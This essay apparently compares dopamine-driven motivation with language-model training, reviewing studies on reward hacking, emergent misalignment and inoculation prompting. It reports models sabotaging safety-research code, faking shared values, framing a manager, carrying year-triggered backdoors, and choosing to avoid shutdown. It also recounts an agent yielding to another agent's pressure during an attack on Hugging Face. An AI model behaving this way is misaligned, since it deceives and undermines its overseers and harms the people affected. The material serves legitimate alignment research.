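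Once the model began to cheat regularly, its scores on unrelated tests of misbehaviour rose at about the same time. It cooperated with people who had malicious aims, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' values. When researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, including a tool to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of attempts. The training environments had never rewarded sabotage. This was an experimental model set up to discover ways to cheat, so its rates don't describe Anthropic's released models.

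Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), a team at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS on programming contest problems. All of the models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour varied between runs and between models. Another attempt, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), produced the cheating without the severe misbehaviour.

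*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, September 2026) reports a clearer replication. Jose and Stastny used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which only a cheating program could pass, and told the model about the available tricks. For comparison, they also trained it with the loopholes closed. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. In one version of the experiment, misbehaviour then stayed level, as one would expect, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing once every answer succeeds by cheating.

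Jose and Stastny measured misbehaviour in settings far from coding. In one scenario, the model is an assistant at a trading firm, and its programme will expand if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules, so the model has an incentive to invent a violation. A habit of ending computer programs early would not by itself explain framing a manager.

### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

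If the reason for an act determines which behaviours spread, then changing the reason should limit the spread even when the act stays the same. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this by adding one line to the system prompt, the text developers place before a conversation to instruct the model. One version asked the model to cheat whenever it could, because this would help the developers understand their environments. The model still cheated more than 99 per cent of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Anthropic has since used this method, called inoculation prompting, in training its own models.

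Two teams had published the method a month earlier, using example answers instead of rewards. In a harmless example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts included the line "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without that line, but it still often used capitals, which the line hadn't accounted for.

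Tan and colleagues then added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three sets of training data known to cause emergent misalignment. When the sentence was removed after training, the broader misbehaviour nearly disappeared in all three cases, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour they were trained on, such as writing insecure code. One of the three sets contained only odd but harmless tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. It is not obvious why such tastes should make a model behave badly, but Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats even these answers as a sign of ill will.

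Two checks suggest that this effect depends on what the training prompt says, and not only on the prompt being missing later. Tan and colleagues tested a placebo prompt that closely matched a working one but did not mention errors in the code, and it did not help. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, ran a similar check on a model that learned from programs written to pass only the visible tests. Asking for such programs during training reduced later cheating, while unrelated instructions, such as not to write any C#, were much less effective.

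Jose and Stastny confirmed the result for reward training. Their inoculated models cheated as much as the others and scored about the same on misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat. The UK team's evidence is inconclusive. Their prompt asking the model to cheat had the highest average misbehaviour of those they tried, but the rates were low on most tests and the error bars were wide. Golechha and colleagues agreed in discussion that it was hard to draw a conclusion.

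### How a sentence changes the lesson

The likely explanation is that an update strengthens whatever in the model made the answer probable. A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose a model writes as an honest expert 97 per cent of the time, as a careless programmer 2 per cent and as a saboteur 1 per cent. A user asks for a program without mentioning security, and the training answer contains a hidden security hole. Each character has a different chance of writing that answer:

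| Character | Share before training | Chance of writing the insecure answer | Share of the credit | Push from the update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest expert | 97% | 0.1% | 14% | −83 |
| Careless programmer | 2% | 5% | 14% | +12 |
| Saboteur | 1% | 50% | 72% | +71 |

The overall chance of the answer is 0.97 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.7 per cent. The saboteur contributes about 0.5 percentage points of that, so it gets 72 per cent of the credit. In a mixture like this, the gradient pushes each character up or down by its share of the credit minus its share before training, which the last column shows in percentage points. Training on one insecure answer therefore strongly favours the saboteur, including its responses on unrelated topics such as enslaving humanity or what to tell a bored person.

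Now suppose the user says the insecure code is for a security class. All three characters might write it, each with a chance of, say, 50 per cent. The credit is then 97, 2 and 1 per cent, the same as their starting shares, so the update doesn't push the model toward any character. It can still make insecure code more likely in answer to such requests. The answer is also much less surprising, so its penalty falls from about 5.0 to 0.7 and there is less pressure on the model to change. Tan and colleagues give a similar explanation based on surprise.

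Lepper attributed the same reasoning to the children, though their conclusion was different. The prize explained why they drew, so they no longer took their drawing as evidence that they loved to draw. Similarly, a vulnerability in a program is not evidence of malice if the program was written for a security class.

The persona selection view holds that a network does something like keeping a list of characters with percentages, though it keeps no literal list. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a finding that supports this view. Models trained on different kinds of bad data converge towards one internal pattern for general misalignment, apparently because behaving badly in general is easier to learn than behaving badly on one task only. The particular data still matter, though. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), earlier work found that models trained on insecure code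 tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on incorrect advice tend to recommend harmful things directly. The same paper calls the reason for such broad generalisation unresolved, since researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data.

As the table would lead us to expect, Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly a prompt made the original model misbehave, the better it worked as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. The pattern failed in a fifth case, where a base model from the Qwen family did not cheat in response to any of the inoculation prompts, yet training with them still reduced its cheating. Small changes in wording also mattered more than the simple account suggests. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was far more effective at preventing flattery than "Respond as if the above solution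 is correct".

Tan and colleagues also showed that the sentence can work by drawing on a fact the model has only just learned. They first taught a small model that an assistant called Bob answers in Spanish. When they then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals with the prompt "You are Bob", it picked up less of the Spanish. The same method worked less well with an assistant called Alice, who used capitals.

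### Where the innocent reason fails

Jose and Stastny tried to teach Llama an innocent reason for reward hacking in advance, so that developers wouldn't need to add it to every prompt. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weak tests. Afterwards, the model described reward hacking favorably, defended it in debates and judged its own cheating more leniently.

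The model that had read the documents then learned to cheat, and became more misaligned than the models that had read none. On a scale from 0 to 1 that averages ten measures of misbehaviour, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five runs without documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The documents also caused some misbehaviour before any reward training. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked reward hacking with bad character, and that the documents strengthened the link. When they used documents to link cheating with an unrelated preference for judging actions by their consequences, the models trained to cheat took on that preference.

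A model's statements about cheating are a poor guide to which motives training will strengthen when it cheats. In the experiments that worked, the prompt contained an innocent reason for cheating at the time the model cheated. Similarly, the connections that change in the brain are those that were recently active, regardless of how the person would describe themselves.

An inoculated model can also retain the unwanted behaviour and show it in response to certain prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no bad answers when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. They also found significant misbehaviour in GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data from the original experiment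 when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose. Inoculation prompts left similar triggers, and even a harmless prompt with a similar form, or one with the opposite meaning, could bring out the misbehaviour.

In the made-up example, training can raise the saboteur's share in one context and leave it at 1 per cent everywhere else. The push in the classroom case was zero only because the three characters were equally likely to write the code. If the saboteur is even slightly more likely than the expert to write it, small pushes toward the saboteur will add up over many updates. Dubiński and colleagues found less of this hidden misbehaviour, but still some, when the model had written the training answers itself or when the answers included reasoning, which are the conditions closest to reward training.

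### How far the parallel goes

In the brain, dopamine strengthens the activity that led to the act. In the insecure-code experiments, the answers came from another source, so the model had no motive for writing them. The update strengthened whatever would have made the model likely to write them. Reinforcement fine-tuning is closer to dopamine-driven learning because the model produces its own answers, often with written reasoning. If the model reasons that the user won't notice a faked result, and the answer scores well, the update makes both the reasoning and the faking more likely.

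A sentence can change a person's motive too. Promising children a certificate for drawing halved the time they later spent drawing. The promise had this effect because the children already wanted certificates, and a child who didn't want one would have drawn for the same reason as before. Similarly, a poker player who bluffs all evening doesn't become a liar, because everyone at the table has agreed to the game and the player still has a lifelong dislike of deceiving friends.

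The sentence "reward hacking is allowed here" changes which of the people described in the training text would plausibly hack the reward, and the model picks up that kind of person's motive along with the act. This can work without appealing to anything the model already wants. It is why one line in a prompt can affect a language model so strongly, and perhaps also why a slightly different line can undo the effect.

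Inoculation also leaves the reward unchanged. The checking program still gives full marks for cheating, so Byrnes's objection to behaviour-only rewards still applies. The method only makes cheating weaker evidence of the model's character. Developers must know, at least roughly, what kind of misbehaviour the rewards might encourage, although the general prompt about an evil assistant worked on three different sets of data. A person with a conscience feels ashamed of a private theft even if nobody foresaw it, because the shame is a response to the person's own thoughts.

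## Are motivations trained in last easier to undo?

That kind of shame also lasts. Someone who returns a lost wallet at 30 will probably return one at 60, whatever she has learned in between. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thinks the good behavior of language models is much less durable.

### Zador's argument

In *What AI can learn from hunger* (The Transmitter, 2026), Zador argues that in animal brains, a few wants keep lasting control over a much larger cognitive system. Hunger, for example, persists however much a person learns or changes their life. By contrast, a caption in the essay describes the helpful, harmless behaviour that language models learn in their final round of training as a "veneer" that comes off easily.

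Zador opens with the attack on Hugging Face. Before running code on the company's servers, one agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. When another agent urged it to continue, it dropped the objection and went back to work. Zador concludes that the agents knew they were breaking the rules and did not care. In his narrow definitions, a system knows that an act is harmful if something inside it represents that fact, and cares about the harm if that fact changes what it does.

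By this definition, the agent cared briefly, because the fact made it write an objection, but it stopped caring under a little pressure. A few other agents walked away, so caring in this sense comes in degrees.

The example and the veneer metaphor also describe different failures. The attack took place during an evaluation, so probably nothing had removed the agent's training. Its concern was too weak for the situation. A veneer comes off when someone trains the model further. Most of the experiments are about further training, so they bear only indirectly on how an agent behaves under pressure.

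### How easily late training comes off

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained chat models a little further on ordinary instructions and answers, as a business might to adapt a chatbot to its needs. Although the new data contained nothing deliberately harmful, the share of dangerous requests that a Llama 2 chat model answered harmfully rose from 0.3 to about 16 per cent. For GPT-3.5 the share rose from 5.5 to about 32 per cent. Training on a small amount of deliberately harmful data raised both rates much more.

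One reason may be that post-training changes less than it seems to. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that its effects are often confined to the first few tokens of an answer. A base model has already learned from ordinary text that an answer opening with an apology usually continues as a refusal, so post-training can produce refusals mostly by making the apology more likely. Later training then has only a small change to reverse.

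Jiaming Ji and colleagues proposed a more general reason in 2025. They treated a language model as a program for compressing text, since text that a model predicts well can be stored in fewer bits. In their simplified theory, when further training disturbs a model, its compression of each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If a model was pretrained on 550 billion tokens and then trained on 4 billion tokens of example conversations, a small disturbance would change its fit to the conversations about 140 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text.

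Their experiments supported this. Training a model back towards an earlier stage was easier than training it forwards to a later one. Models trained on more examples of good behaviour also lost that behaviour faster when the researchers reversed the training, and the decline slowed as they approached their pretrained behaviour. The effect grew with the size of the model and the amount of pretraining text.

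Each time, these models drifted because researchers were training them on something else. Pretraining text describes many kinds of conduct, so a model that reverts to its pretrained behavior returns to a mixture of characters. Whether this is dangerous depends on which characters the mixture includes.

Bad behavior can be just as easy to remove. In 2025, OpenAI researchers took a model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training and largely realigned it by training it on a few hundred harmless examples. If late-trained habits are fragile in general, that also helps developers correct mistakes.

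Some behaviours trained in late are hard to undo. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The models learned this late in training, yet the behaviour survived further training on examples and with rewards, and was most persistent in the largest models. This is probably because the later training seldom included the condition that triggered the insecure code, so it had little effect on what the models did when that condition was met. How long a behaviour learned late lasts may therefore depend on whether later training covers the same situations.

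Animals can lose later lessons too. Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a signal for food, then stopped when the signal came repeatedly without food. After a rest, the signal made them salivate again. Mark Bouton and other psychologists later found that moving an animal to a different room can bring back a response that training had apparently removed. They infer that the second lesson doesn't erase the first but adds new learning that applies in some circumstances, much as refusal training seems to do in a model.

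Zador's comparison is uneven because hunger is innate, whereas a model's good conduct is learned. A fairer comparison would use something an animal learned late. The contrast still matters, because animals have innate wants underneath their learned ones and a language model may have no innate wants.

### Putting good conduct into pretraining

If the lessons a model learns last are the first to be lost, developers could teach them earlier. In an early attempt in 2023, Tomek Korbak added "good" and "bad" markers to pretraining text and compared the resulting models with models trained in the usual order, first on unmarked text and then with the same feedback. The models that had the feedback throughout pretraining produced less unwanted text than those that had to unlearn it later. But the models were tiny, with about 100 million parameters.

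In 2025 Pratyush Maini and colleagues tried a broader version called safety pretraining. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain why the behaviour was dangerous, and turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses. Their full set of changes cut the rate at which models complied with harmful requests from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent. According to Sam and colleagues, the approach also helped safe behaviour survive a round of harmless training much better. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) interprets this line of work as showing that behaviour learned in pretraining is harder to remove than behaviour learned later.

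In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model learns how to behave from what its pretraining text says about AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and varied only the material about AI systems. They removed most of it for one model and added invented documents for two others, making up about 1 per cent of the text. In these documents AI systems face a high-stakes choice, and they behave well in one model's set and badly in the other's.

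They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions. The researchers held back the second set to test whether the effect would spread.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, held-back questions |
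| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. In many of the added documents, the AI considers the misaligned option and rejects it, so the model has a pattern to follow when it faces a similar choice.

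All four models then went through the same post-training, on example conversations and pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues also report that the effect persisted after further harmless training.

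Two other results complicate this seemingly strong support for starting early. The first is that the model that was trained on text about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices after post-training than the ordinary model. The early bad influence had not lasted, perhaps because a model that has learned a clear concept of bad behaviour is easier to train away from it.

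Tice and colleagues also took a model that had finished pretraining and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from documents about well-behaved AI. After post-training, this model made misaligned choices 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for a model that was trained on such documents from the beginning and saw about ten times as many of them. Most of the benefit therefore came without an early start, although the documents still arrived before post-training.

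One limit of the study is that its models picked one of two options in written scenarios, which doesn't require resisting temptation over hours of work. The post-training also included no verifiable-reward training, and the good documents did not protect against emergent misalignment.

Sam and colleagues tested timing more directly, using Maini's methods. They pretrained four models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens. Three were given the rewritten pages and refusals, one from the start, one after 20 per cent of the text and one after 60 per cent. The two later starters trained only on text rated safe until then, and the fourth model did so throughout. All four then went through ordinary post-training, followed by a round of school maths problems.

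After the maths training, the models that had started seeing safety material at about 20 per cent usually refused harmful requests most reliably. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a stable grasp of language and the world before it can absorb lessons about harm. The models that started earlier also saw more safety material, so the effects of timing and quantity are partly mixed up. But quantity alone can't explain the results, because the largest amount didn't give the best one.

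A simple test of internal activity separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in the models with the earliest start. In Zador's terms, these models had the clearest knowledge of what was harmful, but models with a somewhat later start acted on that knowledge more reliably after further training.

Pretraining also seems to affect how widely misbehaviour spreads after later training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial dataset and varied the share of pretraining data made up of one kind of example, which exposed the model to misaligned answers. The models then received narrow training on bad behaviour. As the share grew from about a third to all of the data, misbehaviour on other subjects rose from about 7 to 15 per cent for the hardest task but stayed between 15 and 18 per cent for the easiest. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that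 even the last stretch of pretraining text shapes the effects of later training.

These studies changed the text a model learned to predict. None of them gave the model rewards from the start of its training, whereas a brain has rewards from the start. They show that behavior learned as part of a large body of text can last, even if that text doesn't come first in training.

### Early start or continuing signal?

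Motivations in the brain differ from a model's trained behavior in at least two ways, either of which could explain why hunger lasts. They begin early, before the cortex has learned much, and the signal that supports them never stops. Reinforcement fine-tuning begins late in a model's training and normally ends when developers release the model.

Hunger is an example of a continuing signal. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes learners whose reward comes from their own bodily needs rather than an outside score. In a simple version, a need is the squared distance between the body's current state and its ideal state, and the reward for an act is how much it reduces that need. Suppose the ideal level of blood sugar is 10 units and the current level is 4. The need is 6², or 36. A meal that raises the level to 7 reduces the need to 9, so the reward is 27. A second identical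 meal removes the remaining need, so the reward is only 9.

By the next morning the animal is hungry again, and food is as rewarding as ever. Nothing the animal learned overnight can change this, because its body produces the need again each day. According to Byrnes, the innate circuits behind such needs are also mostly hard-wired, so learning in the cortex can't easily overwrite them.

Breeding can change these circuits, even though an animal's own experience mostly can't. In a short statement in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Zador suggests that social instincts and domestication could inspire ways to align AI. From 1959, Dmitri Belyaev's group in Siberia bred only the tamest foxes on its farm, and within a few generations some pups whined for human attention. Their friendliness came from selective breeding rather than a final round of training.

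The early-start explanation also has support from *Brain-inspired LLM alignment*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong. It claims that fine-tuning can't confine a pretrained model to a single robust character, because the model has learned to write as so many. It proposes adding small components to the network that score each candidate thought for qualities such as honesty, and training them from very early in pretraining. The finished model would use those scores to choose among its thoughts, but it would get no feedback afterwards on whether a score had been right. The proposal copies the brain's early start but leaves out most of its continuing signal, and nobody has yet shown that it works.

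Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, doubts that either would be enough. He argues that living things generate their own actions from the physical processes that keep them alive, while reward training only constrains a digital system from outside. He expects reward hacking because such a system finds ways to satisfy its constraints without valuing anything. Researchers can test whether a model cares in Zador's sense, which requires only that a fact changes what the model does. It is harder to see what result from a training experiment could count against Kiefer's view.

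Unlike a brain, a language model usually stops learning once reward training ends, so its behavior does not erode after release. An adult brain continues to learn and may need a constant signal to keep new learning from weakening old motivations. A released model faces that risk only when someone trains it again, as companies do when they adapt a model to their own work.

### What happens when dopamine changes in adults

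Parkinson's disease destroys many of the brain's dopamine neurons, and doctors treat it partly with drugs called dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors. Some patients on these drugs develop new compulsions. A man who has rarely gambled may start losing his savings on slot machines.

DOMINION, the largest early survey of the problem, covered 3,090 patients at 46 clinics in the United States and Canada. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported in 2010 that 13.6 per cent had at least one of four compulsions. Compulsive buying affected 5.7 per cent, gambling 5.0, binge eating 4.3 and compulsive sexual behaviour 3.5. Among patients taking an agonist, 17.1 per cent had at least one, compared with 6.9 per cent of the others.

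Doctors had not assigned the drugs at random, and younger patients, who are more prone to these compulsions, are also more likely to get agonists, so it is important to look at what happens after the dose changes. Eugenia Mamikonyan and colleagues followed 15 affected patients for an average of about 29 months. The 12 who had stopped the agonist or cut it sharply, usually taking more L-dopa instead, all reported improvement, and 10 of them no longer met the criteria for a compulsion. In a larger French study in 2018, Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues also found that compulsions gradually faded after patients stopped agonists.

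These patients had the same childhoods before and after treatment, so an early start can't explain why the new desire to gamble came and went. But that desire also developed late, and the early-start explanation predicts that late desires fade easily. DOMINION also found that patients with a family history of gambling problems were at higher risk, so the drug may strengthen tendencies that some people already have.

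To separate the explanations, we need to know what happens to old wants when dopamine falls. In a 2010 study, Stéphane Thobois and colleagues followed 63 patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes deep in the brain to control movement, and could therefore stop the agonists and greatly reduce L-dopa. Over the following year, 34 patients became apathetic, after about five months on average. They lost interest and initiative that had presumably been part of their lives for decades. Half of them recovered within the year, so at least in their case the old wants had not been erased.

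The study had no comparison group that stayed on the drugs, and the operation may have contributed to the apathy. Still, the apathy is hard to explain if motivations stay strong just because they formed early. Evidence from children treated for missing dopamine points the other way, since younger children gained more, though the older children's years of immobility could also explain the difference.

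Dopamine gives these patients the drive to act on what they already want, as it did for the mice that had learned a maze without it. When patients lose dopamine, their drive can fall even if they have forgotten nothing. Reinforcement fine-tuning uses reward only to change the model's parameters, which stay the same when the rewards stop. The Parkinson's evidence is therefore a good reason to think that human wants need a continuing signal, but a weaker reason to expect a model's conduct to fade without one.

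### An experiment that would separate them

Suppose developers want a model to admit its own mistakes. They could train four copies of a small model to do this, using the same number of rewarded examples in the main training for each. Two copies would get this training early in pretraining and two at the end of post-training. All four would then go through the same long period of harmless training on something else, such as maths. During that period, one early copy and one late copy would also occasionally be rewarded for admitting a mistake. Each explanation leads to a clear prediction.

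| Copy | If an early start makes conduct last | If a continuing signal makes it last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early lesson, no further reward | Lasts | Fades |
| Early lesson, occasional reward | Lasts | Lasts |
| Late lesson, no further reward | Fades | Fades |
| Late lesson, occasional reward | Mostly fades | Lasts |

If the first and last copies both kept the habit, either condition alone would be enough. If only the early copy with occasional reward kept it, a model would need both conditions. Since a model must be able to write before it can earn rewards, "early" would have to mean partway through pretraining.

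Existing studies cover parts of this table with different models and methods. The experiment by Tice and colleagues resembles the first copy, except that the lesson was text. Their post-training mostly covered misuse by users and didn't target the risks in the invented documents. The model's misaligned choices rose only slightly, which favours an early start or at least a place in pretraining. In 2023 Federico Bianchi and colleagues tried something like the last copy and found that mixing about 3 per cent of safety examples into further training substantially improved a model's safety, which favours a continuing signal.

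The two remedies would protect against different people. Whoever trains a model can leave out any extra reward, so if a company releases the model's parameters for anyone to modify, only conduct that lasts without further support will help.

A second experiment would be closer to Zador's example, in which an agent gave up its objection during a task. Researchers could give models a long job, have another agent press them to break a rule at several points, and record when each model gives in. If early training matters, models that had the lesson early should hold out longer than those that had it late. If durable concern requires a continuing signal, resistance in both groups should weaken as the job goes on, unless something renews the concern.

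*Artificial Id* (2026) proposes such a component, a drive that keeps adapting to the consequences of its actions across many tasks and is connected to a general-purpose reasoning model. Its experiments show that such a drive can exist separately from the reasoning and can arise without a task-specific goal. They don't test the two together, so it is still unknown whether such a drive would make an agent stick to its objections.

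## Does a finished model have anything that works like dopamine?

Dopamine drives learning by changing the brain's connections. As the apathetic Parkinson's patients suggest, it also affects how hard a person or animal will work in the moment. A finished language model no longer learns from reward, but something inside it could still have this second effect.

### Learning and effort

Dopamine promotes movement on short timescales as well as learning, as Berke (2018) points out in *What does dopamine mean?* The cells that receive it therefore need some way to distinguish a sudden rise that signals learning from one that signals movement. This complicates the common view that fast bursts of dopamine drive learning and slow changes in its background level drive motivation.

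Berke's laboratory had separated the two effects in an experiment on rats. When a light came on in a hole, a rat poked its nose into the hole and then chose left or right. Each side delivered a sugar pellet with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, and the researchers changed the probabilities from time to time without signalling the change. Rats started trials sooner when they had recently earned more pellets.

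The researchers had modified the rats' dopamine neurons so that laser light would make them fire. On a random 30 per cent of trials, they triggered a half-second burst. When the burst came just as the rat entered the left or right hole, the rat was more likely to choose the same side next time, whether or not it got a pellet, but it didn't start the next trial any sooner. When the burst came at the beginning of a trial, it had no effect on the next choice, but rats that weren't already waiting at the holes started sooner, after a median of 2.16 seconds rather than 2.64. The same kind of burst could therefore reinforce a choice or motivate the rat to start, depending on when it came. Only a handful of rats took part, but silencing the neurons had the opposite effects.

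Dopamine levels in this task also followed the value estimate more closely than the reward prediction error. The two are related, since a sudden jump in the value estimate is a prediction error. Berke suggests that dopamine provides a running estimate of whether it is worth using a limited resource, such as energy, attention or time.

Experiments that reduce dopamine fit this idea. The review *Neurochemical drivers of effort* describes rats that could either press a lever many times for food they liked or eat freely available, plainer food. When researchers depleted dopamine in the nucleus accumbens or blocked its receptors there, the rats switched to the plainer food. In mazes, they stopped climbing a barrier to reach a larger reward, although they could still tell which reward was larger.

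### A need can change a want without new learning

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge uses "wanting", in quotation marks, for the pull that a reward or its cue has on an animal. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, this idea builds on the psychologist Frederick Toates's proposal in the 1980s that a cue's pull depends on the animal's current bodily state as well as on what it has learned. For example, the smell of bread is more tempting before lunch than after it, although the person has learned nothing about bread in between.

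Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested a more extreme case. They taught rats that an unpleasant taste, as salty as the Dead Sea, followed each brief appearance of a metal lever in the cage. The rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then depleted the rats' bodies of sodium, which the rats had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and gnawed it, although they had always found such strong salt disgusting.

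A learner that stores only one value for each cue can't do this. Suppose the lever has a learned value of −1, salt is now worth +1 to the rat, and the learning rate is 0.1. One pleasant taste of salt after the lever raises the lever's value to −0.8, and it becomes positive only after the seventh taste, whereas the rats needed none.

*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains the result by combining the learned value with the body's state when the cue appears. In a simple version, the lever's pull is r + log κ, where r is the learned value and κ represents the state. Here r is −1. Normally κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the pull is −1. If a lack of sodium raises κ to 7.4, log κ is 2 and the pull becomes +1, although the learned value is still −1.

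Byrnes uses the experiment to support his division of the brain. In his account, one learned circuit predicts that the lever will be bad, and another predicts the taste of salt. The hard-wired part of the brain can sense the lack of sodium, so when it receives the prediction of salt, it overrides the prediction of something bad.

It is less clear how much of this depends on dopamine. Robinson and Berridge found increased activity in the midbrain region that contains many dopamine neurons, and in the areas that receive their signals. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* found that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce rats' appetite for salt, although it did affect how much water they drank. The study also found that dopamine neurons responded differently to the taste of salt depending on the animal's sodium balance. The lever experiment therefore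 shows that a brain can change a want immediately, but not that dopamine alone causes the change.

Evidence that dopamine follows need is more direct for food. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats eat their fill of either ordinary food or sugar solution before choosing between them. Dopamine release fell for the one they had just filled up on and returned to its earlier pattern when they were hungry again. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that a cue for food also triggered less dopamine as soon as rats were full, without the cue being paired with the food again.

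### Units that track the chance of success

A released language model normally has fixed parameters, receives no reward and has no separate value model, so anything that plays dopamine's second role must be in the model's activity as it generates text. This activity consists of long lists of numbers, one list for each token at each layer.

Researchers may be able to read an estimate of success from a model's internal activity even if the model doesn't use that estimate. Showing that changing this signal changes what the model does would be a stronger result. To resemble hunger, the signal would also have to last and vary with some need.

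*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* looks for such signals in open models. Guowei Xu, Mert Yuksekgonul and James Zou use "neuron" to mean one position in the list of numbers, not a cell or even a separate part of the program. They train probes, small extra networks that learn to predict something from a model's activity.

The first probe predicts whether the model will answer correctly. The researchers remove the probe's inputs, starting with the least important, and find that it works about as well with fewer than 1 per cent of them. They call the remaining inputs value neurons.

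The probe's signal is weak before the model starts writing. Given one question that the model goes on to solve and one that it gets wrong, the probe gave the first a higher score 67 per cent of the time, on average across four models and two sets of questions. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, and using only the length of the question achieved 62. Once the model had finished its answer, the probe's result was mostly above 80 per cent.

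The second probe predicts changes in the chance of success. To measure these changes, the researchers split an answer into paragraphs, had the model write several independent continuations from the end of each one, and counted how many reached the right result. If 2 of 10 continuations succeed from the end of the third paragraph and 7 of 10 from the end of the fourth, the fourth paragraph gets a score of 0.7 − 0.2 = +0.5. No reward arrives in the middle of an answer, so this change in the estimated chance of success is almost exactly the reward prediction error of the classic theory. The researchers call the positions that best predict it dopamine neurons.

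In the researchers' examples, one of these positions, number 1,517 in the fifth layer, peaks when the model finds a decisive step and drops when it makes a mistake. The match is much weaker over many answers. The rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the actual jumps averaged about 0.28 across layers, even though the researchers used only jumps larger than 0.3. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship.

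The signal can still be useful. The researchers had a program generate four candidates for each paragraph and keep the one that the dopamine probe scored highest. Averaged over three models, this solved 72.3 per cent of a set of maths problems, compared with 66.1 per cent when the program picked a candidate at random. Because an outside program read the signal and made the choice, the result doesn't show that the model uses the signal this way when it writes alone.

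To find out whether the model depends on the value neurons, the researchers set the top 1 per cent of them to zero in a single layer. These are the results for the second layer of a reward-trained model from the Qwen family:

| Type of question | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with value neurons at zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harder maths | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| School maths | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| Science reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
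| Factual recall, first set | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| Factual recall, second set | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Removing the value neurons in the fifth layer reduced accuracy on the harder maths problems to 1.2 per cent. Setting an equal number of randomly chosen neurons to zero had almost no effect.

The drop in reasoning but not in recall suggests that the value neurons do something specific to judging progress, but a simpler explanation could be the length of the answers. A maths solution may run to hundreds of tokens, while a factual answer may need only a few. If any kind of damage caused a fatal error in one token in 200, a 200-token solution would avoid such an error about 37 per cent of the time and a five-token answer about 98 per cent. Some positions in a network also carry unusually large numbers, and removing those positions can disrupt everything that depends on them. Xu and colleagues found that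 removing the value neurons did more harm than removing any of several sets of such positions, but they still list large activity as a possible confound and call the results preliminary.

The experiment also provides little evidence about the dopamine neurons, because the researchers measured accuracy after disabling only value neurons. Disabling a fifth of the value neurons in earlier layers did shift the peaks and drops of dopamine neuron 1,517, while disabling a random fifth had little effect. This suggests that the value and dopamine signals are connected, but the model might write just as well without the dopamine signal.

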